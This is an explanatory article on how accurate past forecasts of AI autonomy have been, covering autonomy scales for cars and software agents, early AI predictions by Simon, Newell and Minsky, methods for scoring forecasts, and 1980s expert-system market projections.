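# How accurate past forecasts of AI autonomy have been

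## What counts as a forecast of AI autonomy

A forecast of AI autonomy is a prediction that a machine will carry out a task by some date without a person directing it, checking its work or stepping in when it fails. Researchers, companies and governments have made such forecasts since the 1950s, about tasks from chess to medical diagnosis to taxi driving. Many named a year, and most of those years have passed, so the forecasts can be compared with the machines people came to use.

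Many bold predictions about AI are not forecasts of autonomy. A prediction that a program will pass a law exam, for example, concerns skill, because the program could pass and still need a lawyer to read every line of its work on a case. Other predictions concern autonomy but don't specify how much. "Cars will drive themselves on motorways" could describe a car whose driver must watch the road throughout, or one whose driver may sleep. People can't settle whether that forecast came true without knowing which was meant.

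### Four degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which a system carries out a task without a person directing it, checking it or stepping in when it fails. Most forecasts fit one of four degrees of autonomy, and driving has a familiar example of each.

An *advisory* system recommends, and a person decides and acts. A navigation app proposes a left turn; the driver takes it or drives on.

A *supervised* system acts while a person watches and must be ready to step in. In hands-free motorway driving, for example, the car steers, brakes and changes lanes while sensors check that the driver is paying attention, and the driver stays responsible for what happens (S&P Global, *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving*, 2026). The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs, created by automation, that gave operators "very high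 levels of responsibility and very little to do".

A system is *unattended within limits* when it acts alone in a defined setting, with people on call for exceptions. The usual example is a driverless taxi that serves one part of a city. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) puts the taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, in the corresponding class. The people on call are easy to overlook because they help from a distance, which the industry calls remote assistance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) called remote assistance an important operational function for these vehicles and published guidance on training the staff.

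A system *unattended in general* would act alone wherever a competent person could. A hypothetical example is a car that takes any trip a good driver would take, including one along an unmapped farm track in snow. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's guide to the levels of driving automation, reported that no system had reached this point by early 2026.

### The scales behind the four degrees

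These degrees simplify a family of published scales. The oldest, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), comes from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and has ten levels, ranging from human to computer control. At the lower levels, the computer at most offers options and the person chooses. At the middle levels, the computer picks one action and carries it out if the person approves or, slightly higher on the scale, unless the person objects in time. At the top, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the later scales for cars and software back to this one.

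The best known descendant is the scale for driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International's one-page chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), describes each level by what the human has to do. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. At Level 3 the car drives, but the person must take over when prompted. Levels 4 and 5 never require a takeover. A Level 4 feature works only under set conditions, called its operational design domain, such as a particular neighbourhood in good weather, while a Level 5 feature works everywhere.

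In 2025 several groups proposed similar scales for software agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, graded agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help; an approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature; an observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop, and that is all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also arrived at five levels of autonomy, which they adapted from the driving scale. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, made do with three, while *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has six. The scale nearest to the four degrees is one from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, which Lassiter and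 Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, reproduce in their survey of the field. A rough conversion looks like this:

| Degree | Driving level | User's role with an agent | OECD wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 0 (warnings) | Operator | Human support; human-in-the-loop |
| Supervised | 1 to 3 | Collaborator, consultant | Human-on-the-loop |
| Unattended within limits | 4 | Approver, observer | Human-out-of-the-loop |
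| Unattended in general | 5 | Observer | Human-out-of-the-loop |

Some of these placements are arguable. Level 3 is under "supervised" because someone has to stay in the seat, fit to drive. But the driver may look away from the road, and S&P Global notes that liability passes to the manufacturer at this level, so a lawyer might well draw the line there. Software that asks permission before every step is also hard to place. The program carries out the steps, but a person decides on each one, which makes it closer to advisory than to supervised.

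The scales also differ in whether they count the range of situations a system can handle. Driving Levels 4 and 5 require the same amount of human help and differ only in the range of places where the car can drive. The scale of Feng and colleagues leaves range out. They give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but counts as highly autonomous because it runs all day in the background with no one watching. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a separate dimension. Adewumi and colleagues reserve their top level for AI that can develop its own objectives. A forecast of "fully autonomous" machines might therefore mean a narrow device that runs unsupervised, a machine that can do any job a person can, or one that chooses its own goals.

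Judging a forecast of autonomy requires knowing what people did in practice, but some definitions of autonomy describe only the intended design. An SAE level describes the role that the designers expect each party to play. SAE International gives the example of a driver using cruise control who stops watching the road. The driver is neglecting the role but still has it, so the level stays the same. Feng and colleagues likewise define autonomy by how an agent is "designed to operate". Such definitions suit an engineer writing a specification, but they are less useful to a historian of forecasts because two taxis can have the same level even if one calls for help every few streets and the other once a month.

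### Capability, deployment and marketing

Forecasts often conflate capability, deployment and marketing, though each can occur without the others. *Capability* is what a system can do in a test or demonstration. *Deployment* is regular use in real work, outside a trial, with real consequences. *Marketing* is what the seller claims about the system.

Pennant is an invented program that handles refund requests for online shops. Its maker tests it on 1,000 old requests without human help, and in 920 of them it reaches the same decision as an experienced clerk. On the same day, forty shops are using Pennant for live requests. In all of them, a clerk reads each decision the program drafts before sending it, because otherwise a shop with 1,000 requests a week would send out about 80 wrong decisions every week. The maker's website advertises Pennant as a refunds department that runs itself.

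So on the same day, Pennant works unattended within the limits of its test, gives advice in the shops, and is advertised as needing no people at all. Suppose someone had predicted three years earlier that software would be handling refunds without staff by that March. A supporter could accurately cite the test result as evidence for the prediction, and a critic could accurately cite any of the forty shops as evidence against it.

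The gap will sometimes close by itself as the program improves. However, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, while granting that capability has some influence. Developers can make a very able agent consult its user before each action, and can let a mediocre one run alone on simple jobs. If Feng and colleagues are even partly right, a person could forecast the test scores of 2030 perfectly and be badly wrong about who is doing the work. Pennant might reach 990 out of 1,000 and the shops might still keep their clerks, because a manager wants a named person responsible for each refund.

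Marketing also differs from the other two in smaller ways. The hands-free systems that S&P Global describes are sold as "Level 2+" or sometimes "L2++". SAE's scale has no such levels and classes these as Level 2 systems, which require the driver to pay attention. One of the people behind the standard said in an interview that it was not really aimed at the general public, though SAE did publish a simplified version (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021). *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, is stricter with companies and treats a developer's stated level and operating domain as a promise to the public. When a seller overstates how much of the work the AI does, the practice is usually called AI washing.

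### Expert systems and agents

A large share of the forecasts concern two kinds of program. The older is the expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists to give advice or make decisions in a narrow field. Expert systems reached businesses in the 1980s. Software Memories' *AI memories*, the recollections of an analyst who covered the industry at the time, describes them as taking in facts and a question and returning a recommended decision.

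The rules come from interviews. A *knowledge engineer* sits down with a specialist, asks how he or she reaches a judgement, and writes the answers as if-then statements. For a car that will not start, three of them might read:

1. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and is more than five years old, then the battery is worn out.
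3. If the battery is worn out, then recommend a new battery.

A separate part of the program, the *inference engine*, selects which rules to apply. Suppose the user types in that the engine does not turn over, the headlights are dim and the battery is seven years old. Rule 1 fits these facts, so the inference engine adds "the battery is flat" to its list. Rule 2 then fits and adds "the battery is worn out", and rule 3 produces the advice to buy a new one. Many systems worked in the other direction, starting from a possible conclusion, such as a new battery, and asking the user only for the facts needed to confirm it. Either way, the program can list the rules it used, so a mechanic can inspect the reasoning. But the program can't reason beyond its rules. Because none of them mentions cables, it would still recommend a new battery if the true cause were a corroded cable.

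Because the inference engine contains no knowledge of cars, a company could sell it empty, as a "shell", for customers to fill with their own rules. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, traces the first shell to MYCIN, a Stanford program that helped doctors choose treatments for infections, with its medical knowledge removed. The number of rules roughly indicates a system's size. According to Software Memories, any product could handle tens of rules and a good one could handle hundreds, but thousands were difficult and few systems grew that large. Shadbolt quotes a 1987 lecture in which the researcher Alan Bundy described the typical British commercial system as one that diagnosed faults in a single piece of equipment with fewer than 100 rules. The analyst remembered that Teknowledge, in his view the most hyped vendor, demonstrated its product to customers with a wine adviser that had about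 40 rules.

An agent, in the current sense, is a system built on a language model that plans and takes a series of actions. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to software tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet and run it in a loop. Given the goal "find three quotes for hiring a van and put them in a table", the model writes out a first action, such as a web search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which writes out the next action, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished. The model selects each step as it goes, without hand-written rules for van hire, so the same agent can attempt tasks its developers never considered and can fail in ways they didn't foresee.

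Usage is looser than this definition. Lassiter and Bent find no standard meaning of "agent", even between two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents by the result for the customer, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by how the software runs, as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found companies applying the word to everything from a program that answers a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. Some users are confused too. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 experiment by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when they had to take over from an agent. Someone who forecasts that "agents" will be common by a given year therefore commits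 to very little without specifying what the agents will do and who will be watching them.

### Four waves of forecasts

- 1957 to 1970: Founders of AI research, among them Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, predicted that machines would match people at chess, at most kinds of work and in general intelligence, within periods that ran from a few years to two decades.
- 1980 to 1987: Companies forecast that expert systems would spread specialist skill through industry, and governments backed the idea with money, from Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1981 to the £350 million Alvey programme in Britain that Shadbolt describes.
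- 2012 to 2020: Carmakers and technology companies announced the years in which cars would drive themselves on public roads, many of them between 2017 and 2021.
- 2023 to 2026: AI developers and forecasters predicted that agents would take over programming, office work and research, and from late 2024, by the dating of Mitchell and colleagues, companies marketed agents as the next big advance in AI.

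## Turning a prediction into a claim that can be checked

Few of the people who forecast machine autonomy wrote with a future examiner in mind. Their predictions come from banquet speeches, magazine interviews and books on management, so a checker first has to rewrite each one as a claim that two strangers would mark the same way. That means going back to the original wording and noting:

1. the task the machine will do;
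2. the degree of autonomy, and whether the forecast concerns capability or deployment;
3. the setting in which the machine will work;
4. the scale of use, from a single machine to a whole industry;
5. the date of the forecast and the date on which it falls due;
6. the probability, if the forecaster gave one.

If the forecaster named no setting or no date, the checker leaves a blank and does not supply a plausible one.

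The last step is to write a resolution criterion, the test for whether the forecast came true, before looking at what happened, because hindsight strongly influences judgment. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) notes that people even misremember their own failed predictions as correct, and advises relying only on what the forecaster wrote at the time. The checker of an old forecast usually knows the outcome already. Two people can avoid this problem if one writes the criterion from the text alone and the other looks up the result. Someone working alone can write a strict criterion and a generous one, and report both results.

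### A chess champion by 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the four predictions.

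The chess prediction is the easiest to check. The task is playing chess, the setting is top-level competition, and the scale is one machine. The degree of autonomy is unattended within limits, since a champion chooses its own moves. The forecast was made in 1957, with a deadline of 1967 and no stated probability. A reasonable criterion would be that a computer beats the reigning world champion in a match of several games, without human help in choosing moves during play.

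IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, 40 years after the forecast instead of 10, so the forecast was wrong. On a stricter reading, the predicted event still hasn't happened, because Kasparov's title was not at stake and no computer has ever held it. The exemption about the rules was presumably meant for such cases, but it doesn't make the forecast correct, because computers were still too weak at the deadline. Even in an admiring magazine article from 1970, three years later, the strongest claim was that a leading program outplayed "some gifted amateurs".

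The other three predictions show why the criterion has to be set before anyone looks at the results. Simon told the same audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that "a competent judge" had found the result aesthetically interesting. If one competent judge is enough, the music prediction had nearly come true when he made it, but if it takes a consensus of critics, it may have failed in 1967 and for decades after. The wording doesn't settle which standard applies, and a checker who picks one after hearing the music is only judging by personal taste. The word "important" creates the same problem in the theorem prediction.

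Checking the psychology prediction requires an accurate quotation. As Conversable Economist gives it, theories would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", which describes almost any theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a chapter on Simon, quote the full ending: "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Leaving out the last words turns a bold claim into one that could hardly fail. Dates can be wrong too. Chessprogramming's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection that puts the speech in 1956. That error barely changes the result for a ten-year forecast, but it would matter for a two-year one.

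Simon also said in the speech that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people had applied their minds to. This is the speech's boldest prediction and the only one without a date, so nobody can score it.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", came due in 1980. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to Simon (1960), *The New Science of Management Decision*. Writers often date it to Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, which would make it due in 1985, but a library catalogue lists the 1960 book as an earlier edition of that one under another title.

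The surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, changes the meaning of the claim more than the date does. Simon was describing what would be possible "technologically". He then turned to what would happen economically, using the principle of comparative advantage, under which work goes to whoever is *relatively* better at it. Suppose a machine is ten times as fast as a person at processing invoices and twice as fast at mending roofs. A firm with only a few of these machines will use them all for invoices and have people mend the roofs, even though the machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving. He expected them to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

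The passage contains a sweeping forecast about capability and a modest one about deployment. Critics who read "capable of" as "in use" accuse Simon of predicting a world without workers, which he expressly did not do. Muehlhauser goes further and doubts, given the context, that Simon had human-level machines in mind. That seems too generous. Comparative advantage explains who would get the work, but it doesn't narrow the words "any work", and by 1980 machines were nowhere near capable of that.

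The deployment forecast has done better. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) studied Simon's 1960 essay about the corporation of 1985 and judged that its predictions "hold up remarkably well", perhaps unlike his better-known ones about AI research. However, Langlois was building his own theory on Simon's idea and did not test a list of claims against fixed criteria, so his verdict is an informed impression.

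### The forecast in *Life* magazine

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a November 1970 *Life* article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky said it would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The prediction gives many criteria by the standards of the time, and its latest date is clearly 1978. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic.

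Minsky denied having said it. According to evidence collected by Muehlhauser, histories of the field report that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and he called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's developers, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". However, Minsky later said he had thought at the time that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, and Muehlhauser could trace him endorsing that range only as far back as 1981. It is fair to count the sentence as a failed forecast published by *Life*, but not as one of Minsky's own.

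Minsky did write in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". This prediction is much harder to check than the disputed quotation, because a generation might be 20 years or 30, and "substantially" leaves room to count a partial success. The disputed quotation probably became famous because it is so much easier to check.

Even careful copying can change a prediction's meaning. In the magazine, the machine will begin to educate itself "with fantastic speed", but in Muehlhauser's transcription it "will be able to" do so. The error turns a prediction of what the machine will do into one of what it could do.

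Forecasters also revise their dates, so a checker who looks only at the latest version can overlook earlier misses. Muehlhauser's collection includes several forecasts by the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that a machine able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" was about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. The target also moved a little, from a "useful" brain to one that would far surpass any human. Revising a forecast isn't dishonest, and is usually better than not revising it, but each version is a separate forecast with its own due date, and the 1962 one still counts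 as a miss.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is *hit or miss*, which records whether the event met the criterion by the due date. It works for any dated forecast, but it gives the same score to a forecast that missed by a month and one that missed by a century. It also favours cautious forecasters, who can score hits by predicting what is already under way.

The *lateness ratio* deals with the first problem. It is the time the event really took, divided by the time the forecast allowed:

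lateness ratio = (year it happened − year of forecast) ÷ (year due − year of forecast)

A ratio of 1 means exactly on time, and anything below 1 means early. If the event still hasn't happened, the formula with the current year in place of the first term gives a minimum, which rises every year. Applied to three of the early forecasts, it gives these results:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Years late | Lateness ratio |
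|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer as world chess champion (1957 speech) | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Chess program to "master the masters" (*Life*) | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 | 22 | 5.4 |
| Machines capable of any human work (1960 book) | 1960 | 1980 | Not by 2026 | At least 46 | At least 3.3 |

The second row is Darrach's own prediction that a program called Mac Hack would probably reach that level in four or five years. The date in the row is the later year, and "the masters" is taken to include the world champion. A looser reading would give an earlier event and a lower ratio. In the third row, driving counts as work, and no car could yet make every trip that a good driver can.

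The table also shows that the ratio makes errors in short forecasts look larger. Darrach's forecast was off by eight fewer years than Simon and Newell's but has a worse ratio, because he allowed only five years. If an event forecast for next year happens two years late, the ratio is 3, though few people would call that a serious error, so it is best to give the number of years alongside the ratio. The lowest ratio in the table is for the only event that has not happened.

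For forecasts that contain a number, such as sales or vehicles on the road, the natural measure is the *error in quantity*, which is the actual figure minus the forecast, or one divided by the other. But the count may include the wrong things. For example, forty shops use Pennant, the invented refund program from the previous section, with a clerk checking every decision. A forecast of fifty shops would be off by only ten, but a forecast of fifty shops *without clerks* would be off by fifty, because no shop uses Pennant without one.

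The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, but suppose they had put 90% on each of their four predictions, and a judge in 1967 had accepted the music prediction and rejected the other three. Each miss contributes 0.9² = 0.81 and the hit contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, so their score is (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 4 = 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50% on each. A sceptic who had put 20% on each would have scored (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 4 = 0.19. If the judge had rejected the music prediction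 too, the scores would have been 0.81 and 0.04. With so few forecasts, one vague criterion changes both scores a lot.

The Brier score also doesn't adjust for how hard the questions were. Anyone can score close to 0 by giving 99% to events that are almost certain, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions. Like hit-or-miss scoring, it doesn't measure how late an event was.

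### Who does the marking

The result depends on who applies the measure. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, filled his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order, with instructions to mark a statement true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In the other 11%, the volunteers could not classify the statement. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 102 right out of 108, and 127 out of 147.

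The volunteers' figure of 42% is open to question. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the assessments, though averaging by volunteer hardly changes the result. A second group, which worked without random order or blinding, judged the predictions more harshly. Even so, no plausible adjustment would raise 42% to the 94% or 86% in the commissioned reviews. Part of the difference may come from how each party divided the book into claims, since their totals were 108, 147 and 172. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the predictions were so specific, but they were less impressed by Kurzweil's use of feedback. The scores of the expert-systems analyst Harmon need similar care because he graded his own forecasts.

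### Sorting predictions by type

The same paper proposes sorting predictions into four types before scoring them. *Timelines and outcome predictions* give dates for milestones. *Scenarios* describe what will follow if certain conditions hold. *Plans* are claims that a given approach will achieve a goal if someone carries it out. *Issues and metastatements* cover problems with an approach, including claims that it can't work, and remarks about the field as a whole. The paper also classifies predictions by how the forecaster reached them: a causal model, the extension of a trend, comparison with similar cases (the "outside view"), philosophical argument, expert judgement or non-expert judgement.

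The types are useful because they separate conditional forecasts from dated ones. If nobody carries out a plan, the prediction attached to it is void and should not count as a miss. The types also let a collector pick out the forecasts that have dates, as the team did with a database containing 95 of them. The list of methods helps with a passage like Simon's, where the claim about capability rested on his expert judgement and the claim about jobs on an economic model. The claim about jobs has held up better, which agrees with the paper's general finding that models outperform judgement.

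When a statement doesn't look like a prediction, Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable version that evidence could refute, without weakening or strengthening it to favour one side. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring sentence. From his argument they extract only the claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, which someone could at least test.

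They don't always follow their own advice. They classify the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, as a plan, and they call its predictions very wrong because machines had still not mastered the tasks it listed. But the proposal predicted only "a significant advance" on one or more of those tasks over the summer, and it is less clear whether ten people made one in two months.

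The scheme has a larger gap for autonomy, because neither list covers how much human help a machine will need or whether anyone will use it outside a laboratory. "By 1990 programs will advise doctors on infections" and "by 1990 programs will treat infections without doctors" are both timeline predictions, and both could come from the same expert's judgement, but a hospital could make the first one true without considering the second.

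## Expert systems: what was forecast

Between about 1980 and 1988, researchers, consultants and governments predicted that expert systems would become important. Some described the work the programs would do, such as diagnosing faults or advising on loans, and many estimated how much customers would spend on them. Sales forecasts are not forecasts of autonomy, because a company can buy many programs and still have a person check every answer. But most of the forecasts from this period that can be checked are about sales, because they gave dates and figures, which the descriptions of the work rarely did.

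### Matching experts and replacing them

*Expert Systems* (1983), which a London consultancy wrote for large companies through its Butler Cox Foundation, reported that programs had recently equalled or outdone human experts in some fields. But it found that only one of the 41 systems it listed had made a genuine commercial impact. That system, R1, worked out how to configure computers for the manufacturer DEC. The report also warned that most of the programs contained so little information about their own assumptions and limits that only experts could use them. Such a program may match a specialist in a test but can't replace one, because someone has to know when its answer is wrong.

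Most descriptions from the time presented expert systems as advisory. The Computer Museum's text for a 1985–86 exhibit described an expert system as a source of advice on one subject, comparable to a human specialist. Butler Cox expected the programs to be useful in training, in advice and as guides to complicated software. Its examples of advice were fault diagnosis, insurance broking, tax returns and welfare rights. A looser definition from the British Computer Society's specialist group covered systems that offer intelligent advice or take an intelligent decision, which are different degrees of autonomy.

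The bolder forecasts came from people who built the systems. Edward Feigenbaum led the Stanford group behind MYCIN and several other early programs. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge would become a commodity for sale and a source of national wealth. This economic forecast could come true even if programs only gave advice. Frederick Hayes-Roth, a founder of Teknowledge, went further in the early 1980s and predicted systems that would reproduce human expertise and apply it autonomously. Taken literally, this means systems would at least work unattended within limits. But he specified no task, setting or date, so nobody can score the forecast.

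By the end of the period, Feigenbaum was writing about companies that already used expert systems. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) covered cases such as a British pension adviser and included chapters on preserving and selling expertise and on "working smarter". Those are aims for a firm that keeps its specialists and spreads what they know.

A single page could suggest both that expert systems would replace people and that they would only advise them. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) said that expert systems let computers solve problems that only people could tackle before. Its examples were programs that might help a doctor with a diagnosis, advise a bank officer on a loan, or assist a telephone engineer in finding a fault. Readers could remember this as a forecast of replacement or of advice, depending on whether they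 recalled the general statement or the examples. Simon's sweeping claim about "any work that a man can do" also appeared next to a modest one.

The closest thing to a dated forecast of less human involvement was about building expert systems rather than using them. Richard Duda, head of expert systems at Fairchild, told Butler Cox in 1983 that the proper goal was a program that could understand ordinary text typed by an expert and write its own rules from it. Such a program would remove the need for a knowledge engineer, but not for the expert. Duda thought it optimistic to expect this within 20 years, and no program in ordinary use did it by 2003. He also said that if research into areas such as induction and perception advanced as fast as its practitioners hoped, the limited systems of 1983 marked the start of a revolution. Otherwise, he said, expert systems might prove a passing fad.

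### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japan announced a project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers in which expert systems would play an important part. According to Butler Cox, the project was to run for about ten years and lead to commercially viable products by the mid-1990s. The planners started almost from scratch because they believed that conventional computer designs couldn't meet their targets. Their machine would have a store of knowledge, a system for managing it, and hardware and software for drawing inferences from it. Users would be able to ask it questions in ordinary language, by speech or with pictures. The wider aim was to make Japanese industry the world leader in information technology.

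These goals concerned capability and market share, and none specified a degree of autonomy. A computer that understands a spoken question and reasons its way to an answer is still advisory if a person then decides what to do. Foreign readers, however, often took the project as a plan for machines that would do the thinking.

The project began in 1982 and centred on ICOT, a research institute in Tokyo. Accounts of its cost range from a little over $300 million to more than $400 million, partly because the yen rose sharply during the project. ICOT built working parallel computers and a programming language for them. But in June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was ending with many of its goals unmet, and that Japan's trade ministry was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

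The project failed as a forecast of products that companies would buy by the mid-1990s, even though Japan funded it for a decade. It influenced other people's forecasts much more than it influenced computing. Butler Cox traced the real impetus for investment in expert systems to the 1981 announcement, and estimated in 1987 that Europe alone had since invested several billion dollars, some of it through public programmes set up in response to Japan.

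### How large the market was supposed to become

In 1986 the *Los Angeles Times* article *Software Gang Puts ‘Experts’ in the Office* reported revenue projections for the expert-system industry by DM Data, an Arizona consulting firm. DM Data put revenue at $74 million in 1985 and forecast $140 million for 1986, $245 million for 1987, $385 million for 1988, $570 million for 1989 and $810 million for 1990. The $810 million figure also appears in a 1985 projection reproduced by the computer scientist Brian Gaines, which put the whole AI market at $4,245 million in 1990. Because the figures match, both probably come from the same forecast.

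Other forecasts were similar or higher. The Government of Canada (1985) wrote that the world market for expert systems could exceed $1.2 billion within five years. Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, reported a forecast by the research firm International Resource Development that revenue from all AI hardware, software and services would grow from $70 million in 1983 to $8 billion in ten years.

Later estimates were far lower. Paul Harmon, who edited a monthly newsletter on expert systems, estimated in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) that American vendors of tools for building expert systems earned $80.5 million from products in 1989, or $104.7 million with consulting. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put the 1993 world market for all AI at about $900 million.

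| Forecast | Market | Due | Amount | Nearest later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development, 1983 | All AI | 1993 | $8,000 million | $900 million worldwide in 1993 |
| Projection reproduced by Gaines, 1985 | All AI | 1990 | $4,245 million | $900 million worldwide in 1993 |
| Government of Canada, 1985 | Expert systems, worldwide | 1990 | Over $1,200 million | None on the same basis |
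| DM Data, 1986 | Expert systems | 1989 | $570 million | $105 million for US tool vendors |

The top row is the fairest comparison because both figures are for 1993 and cover AI in general. The forecast was about nine times too high. It implied growth of 61% a year, while actual growth, from $70 million to $900 million, was 29% a year. That would still be fast growth in most industries, which may be why people in the business could feel that things were going well while the forecasts failed.

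The other comparisons are less exact. T. Grandon Gill, who surveyed what had become of early expert systems, found in 1995 that a market predicted to reach $4 billion had proved smaller by an order of magnitude. That prediction is close to the projection for all of AI, which was five times the $810 million projected for expert systems, so his finding doesn't test the smaller projection. The size of the shortfall also depends on what is counted. The Commerce Department's worldwide figure for 1993, $900 million, is about a fifth of the $4,245 million forecast for 1990. But only slightly over $200 million of it, about a twentieth of the forecast, was sales and licence fees collected by vendors in North America. Gill's factor of ten lies between the two. McKellar repeated the $900 million figure in a trade magazine article, *Artificial intelligence*, and noted that it included robotics and speech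 recognition as well as expert systems, so it may make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Harmon's estimate probably covers less than DM Data's forecast, which the newspaper described only as industrywide revenue. Harmon counted American tool vendors and left out ready-made expert systems, the computers that customers bought to run the tools, and ordinary software houses. He guessed that the software houses' consulting was worth over $20 million. The research firm Ovum had just published figures about twice his, which he attributed to its ignoring discounts and site licences. Doubling his total and adding the software houses gives about $230 million, still only 40% of the $570 million that DM Data expected for 1989.

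His figures also don't quite agree with each other. In the text, he says that vendors of mid-sized tools earned about $30 million in 1989 on 4,500 sales, but his table gives $23.5 million, the text's figure for 1988. The text is more plausible because it implies about $6,700 per tool in both years. He also says that consulting typically adds 35% to 40% to a vendor's income from tools, but the table adds 30%. Using the higher figures throughout would raise the 1989 total from $105 million to about $122 million. The table's printed total for its 1990 projection is $131.1 million, but the parts add up to $141.1 million. Correcting all of this would still leave a large gap between his figures and DM Data's.

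Analysts disagreed even about the size of the market in past years. Butler Cox found that market researchers' estimates of American spending on expert systems in 1986 ranged from $400 million to $1 billion. DM Data's figure for the whole industry that year was $140 million. Forecasters who started from such different figures could agree on the growth rate and still differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

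Even exact sales figures would not show how autonomous expert systems were. The best-selling tool in Harmon's survey, VP-Expert, cost $249 and had sold about 60,000 copies, but a large portion of those went to schools, where students' copies counted as sales without doing anyone's job.

### Harmon's marks for his own forecasts

Each January, Harmon estimated what vendors had sold and predicted the year ahead. He called his method "less than scientific". He asked vendors and users for figures, added notes from conversations, and adjusted everything until it was more or less consistent. He trusted the overall picture but no specific number, and said that when he later obtained better information, his estimates had usually been a little high. His review of 1989 allows the following comparison, in units sold:

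| Type of tool | 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Estimate for 1989 | Forecast ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | About 4,500 | 1.56 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | About 237 | 1.69 |
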